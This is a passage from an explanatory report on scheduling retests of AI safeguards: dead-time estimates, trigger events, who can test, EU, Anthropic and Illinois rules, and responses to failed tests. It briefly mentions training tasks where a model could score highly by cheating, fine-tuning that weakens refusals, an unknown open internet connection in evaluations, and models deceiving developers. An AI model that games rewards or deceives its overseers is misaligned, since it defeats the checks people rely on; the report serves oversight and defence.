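Moving the quick test to before the release hardly changes the average. It is still worth doing, because attackers who target new versions could concentrate their attempts in those three days.

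The 90% is as uncertain as q, and the result depends heavily on it. Anthropic runs a check of this sort on its training environments, looking for tasks where a model could get a high score by cheating. Before Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, the check found numerous problems, which staff fixed, but it did not catch others in time to prevent training on them. Anthropic has not measured the check's effectiveness, so it could not give a value for C.

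Testing after changes also depends on somebody knowing about each change. If one harmful change in five goes unrecorded, it triggers no quick test and goes unchecked until the audit. The dead time then rises to 7.3%, which is worse than with full quarterly tests alone. The open internet connection in Irregular's exercises was a fault of this kind, since neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about it. A quick test every Monday would also cover unrecorded changes. With about one change a week, it gives almost the same dead time, 2.9%, as a test within three days of each change.

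Some changes are risky enough to justify a full test. Suppose ten of the 50 changes are new weights with a 4% chance of harm each, and the other 40 are small edits with a 0.25% chance each. Harmful changes still occur once every two years on average, but new weights account for four-fifths of them. If the company runs a full test of the whole product before each new set of weights goes live, and quick tests after the small edits, the dead time falls to about 0.1%. With ten full tests on fixed dates and quick tests after every change, it would be 0.6%. Both figures assume that the full tests are spread evenly over the year and find every failure.

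### Events that should trigger a test

| Event | Possible fault | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, even for a minor update | The model refuses less often | Harmful requests, with reasoning on and off |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | Harmless data has weakened refusals | The same requests, sent to the customer's version |
| A changed system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) | New instructions outweigh the safety training | Harmful requests through the finished product |
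| A changed filter or monitor | A later stage discards correct alarms | Known-bad transcripts inserted into live traffic |
| A new tool | The model can act where it could previously only answer | Harmful tasks that use the tool |
| A new supplier or test environment | The isolation is incomplete | Attempts to connect to outside addresses |

Settings that seem to concern only cost, such as how long a model reasons before it answers, belong on the list too.

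Events outside the company can also make an old result unreliable. Someone may publish a new way of disguising requests, or another developer may report a fault in a system from the same supplier. Anthropic's July 2026 review, for example, was a response to OpenAI's disclosure.

Running an automatic test after every change is safer than testing only after "significant" changes. People may be poor judges of significance, as the damage from 100 harmless training examples suggests. A company can then use judgement only to decide which changes need more thorough testing.

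### Who can run the tests

Often one firm develops a model and another, the deployer, builds a product on it. The developer knows when the weights change and can read the model's reasoning and activations, but it may not know the deployer's prompt, tools or filters. The deployer can test the finished product by sending it requests, but it usually can't look inside the model and may not hear about a change to the developer's filters. Neither firm sees all N changes, so each has to tell the other about its own. The deployer can also ask to stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one.

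If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the developer keeps the weights, so it can send every new version its standard set of harmful requests before the customer gets access. It can do this without reading the customer's data.

Independent evaluators need the developer's cooperation. The safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks companies to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the chain of thought where there is one. Evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, so that they can measure how much the safeguards contribute. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business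 days. Companies are exempt for models they can show are about as safe as an earlier one.

Anyone with suitable computers can test an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, and examine its activations. But the original developer doesn't know who has fine-tuned it, and can test only its own copy and the versions that others publish. A firm that modifies a downloaded model therefore has to test the result itself. One advantage it has over users of an online service is that its copy changes only when the firm changes it.

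The best time for a developer to test an open-weight model is before release, when it can fine-tune the model and see how well the refusals survive. In their chapter, Samwald and colleagues require safeguards to be robust enough for the way a company distributes its model, and list fine-tuning attacks among the pressures those safeguards should withstand.

### What laws and company policies require

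*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) has the most detailed rules on reassessment. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require yearly audits of the largest developers starting in 2028.

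| Requirement | When | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| EU code: light evaluations | At trigger points the company chooses | The model, for example by automatic tests |
| EU code: full risk assessment | Before release, when the case for safety weakens, and every six months for the most capable models | The model and its safeguards, though earlier results can be reused |
| EU code: framework assessment | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for doubt | The company's procedures and whether it follows them |
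| Anthropic: Risk Report | Every three to six months | Evidence about models and safeguards, old or new |
| Anthropic: procedural review | About once a year | Whether the company followed its policy |
| Illinois: independent audit | Every year from 2028 | Compliance with the company's published framework, and internal controls |

#### The EU code

The code comes closest to the change-driven schedule. A company that deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the case for its safety must finish a new full assessment before putting the changed model on the market. The listed grounds include further training, new tools, more computing power for reasoning, and serious incidents or near misses involving a similar model, which would cover a fault at a competitor.

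The six-month rule has a gap, because a company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed since the last one. If the model stops refusing requests it used to refuse, its tendencies have changed, but the company knows this only if it has tested for it. The light evaluations between updates should reveal such changes, and the company has to describe and justify the trigger points it picks for them. The code suggests defining these trigger points by time, computing power, stage of development, user access or the tools a model can use, none of which clearly covers an edit to a filter or prompt.

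If the six-monthly assessment were the only test and it found every fault, the illustrative company would have a dead time of about 12%. The code sets no maximum dead time. A company may express a risk estimate as a probability or as a word such as "moderate".

#### Anthropic's policy

A Risk Report has to describe the safeguards on each model it covers and discuss how effective they are, but the policy doesn't require a new test for every report. Anthropic promises to track changes to the safeguards it has described and report them, generally in the next Risk Report, which may be months later. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), a comparison of company policies, shows that an earlier version of the policy had the company's leaders re-approve safeguards at least once a year.

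Between reports, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. An update that made a public model refuse fewer requests without making it more capable would not meet the first condition.

The policy does include direct tests of one safeguard, the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic plans to have its own staff keep attacking them and to reward outsiders who get past them. It sets no interval or failure rate for these tests, but promises that the classifiers will stay at least as robust as the first ones it used.

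Outside review covers less, and under the policy the yearly third-party review concerns procedure, "not substantive outcomes". A full external review of a Risk Report is required only if a model has reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version omits important information. According to Anthropic's change log, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request one since April 2026.

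#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the Future of Life Institute included in its comparison, requires automated tests before deployment. These tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyber attacks, and the results go into a report. The results don't depend on how well the model refuses harmful requests.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reached version 3.0 in September 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this framework and OpenAI's among nine policies built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company plans stronger protection. A retest schedule based only on capability would miss the typical fine-tuning fault, in which a model becomes much more likely to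 comply with harmful requests without becoming more capable. But both companies have signed the EU code, so its rules on changes and its six-month updates still apply to them.

#### Illinois

The Illinois law applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), describes it as the first American state law to require third-party audits of AI models. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and the audits start on 1 January 2028.

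The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and assesses its internal controls. This is like inspecting a chemical plant's maintenance records and interviewing its manager without closing a valve to test it. A developer's framework has to explain how it uses third parties to assess how well its safeguards work, so an auditor could discover that the promised tests never took place. But a developer that ran a poor test on time could still pass the audit.

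The law protects the auditor's independence. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, payment can't depend on the result, and the auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs. The public sees a redacted report and a summary. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

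### Responding to a failed test

Many failed tests will be false alarms. If each quick test has a 5% chance of failing a sound safeguard, 50 tests a year produce about 2.5 false alarms and 0.45 real detections, so only 15% of alarms are real. Repeating each failed test with fresh requests would reduce false alarms to about one every eight years. The repeat should use more requests than the first test, so that a deteriorated safeguard is less likely to pass it.

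The company can act before the second result arrives. If it has kept the previous weights, prompt and filter settings, it can restore them within hours and lose only the improvement the change was meant to bring. This rollback works if the latest change caused the fault. But when a yearly audit finds a fault that the quick tests missed, any of the last 50 changes could have caused it, so the previous version probably has it too.

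The company can also use saved versions to find the change that caused the fault. It can test the version from the middle of the year, then the one from the middle of whichever half the fault began in, and so on. About six tests identify one harmful change among 50, provided the fault has been present ever since. They also show when the fault began, a date that is missing for several of the faults AI companies have disclosed.

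If there is no sound version to return to, the company has to restrict or withdraw the model. The EU code requires companies to restrict or withdraw a model, as necessary, when they can't show that its risks are acceptable, and it also mentions recall. It then requires new safeguards and another full round of assessment. A developer can withdraw an online model by switching it off. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so an open-weight developer can only warn users and publish a patch or corrected version, which some users will never install.

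Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations in July before it knew how many runs were affected. Halting them was easier than withdrawing a product because no customers depended on them.

#### Searching for missed demands

Repairing the safeguard doesn't address the demands it has already missed, so the company also needs to search its records for them, starting from the last test that could have found the fault. If the quick test can't detect the fault, the search needs to start from the last audit, even if the model has passed quick tests since.

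The records have to cover the whole period in which the safeguard might have been failing. A company that audits once a year but deletes transcripts after three months could search only a quarter of that period. According to its log of changes, Anthropic had completed an internal report by April 2026 on how different data-retention rules could improve its safeguards. Its policy includes a plan to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for problems, including training that departs from its published principles. Keeping more conversations exposes customers to more risk if the records leak, and the EU code's examples of monitoring include logging methods that protect privacy.

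A search can also help the people harmed. After the July review, Anthropic contacted the three organisations within three days of identifying the break-ins. The two it reached began repairs with its help. It also gave PyPI's operators the technical details needed to recognise the malicious package.

The EU code requires companies to report some failures to the authorities. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model played a part, and two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The first report gives the incident's start and end dates, or the best estimates of them. A final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, must analyse the cause, including any safeguards that failed. These reports could eventually provide the durations needed to calculate dead time.

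Illinois allows 72 hours, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrower. All but one of its categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the other covers models that deceive their developers in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations probably would not have qualified under it.

The repaired safeguard needs the full test again, because a repair is also a change and can itself do damage. The company should then add the failure to its record of changes and revise q. One harmful change in 50 gives an estimate of 2%, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.1% to 9%, so a company would need several such failures before it could base its test schedule on its own experience.
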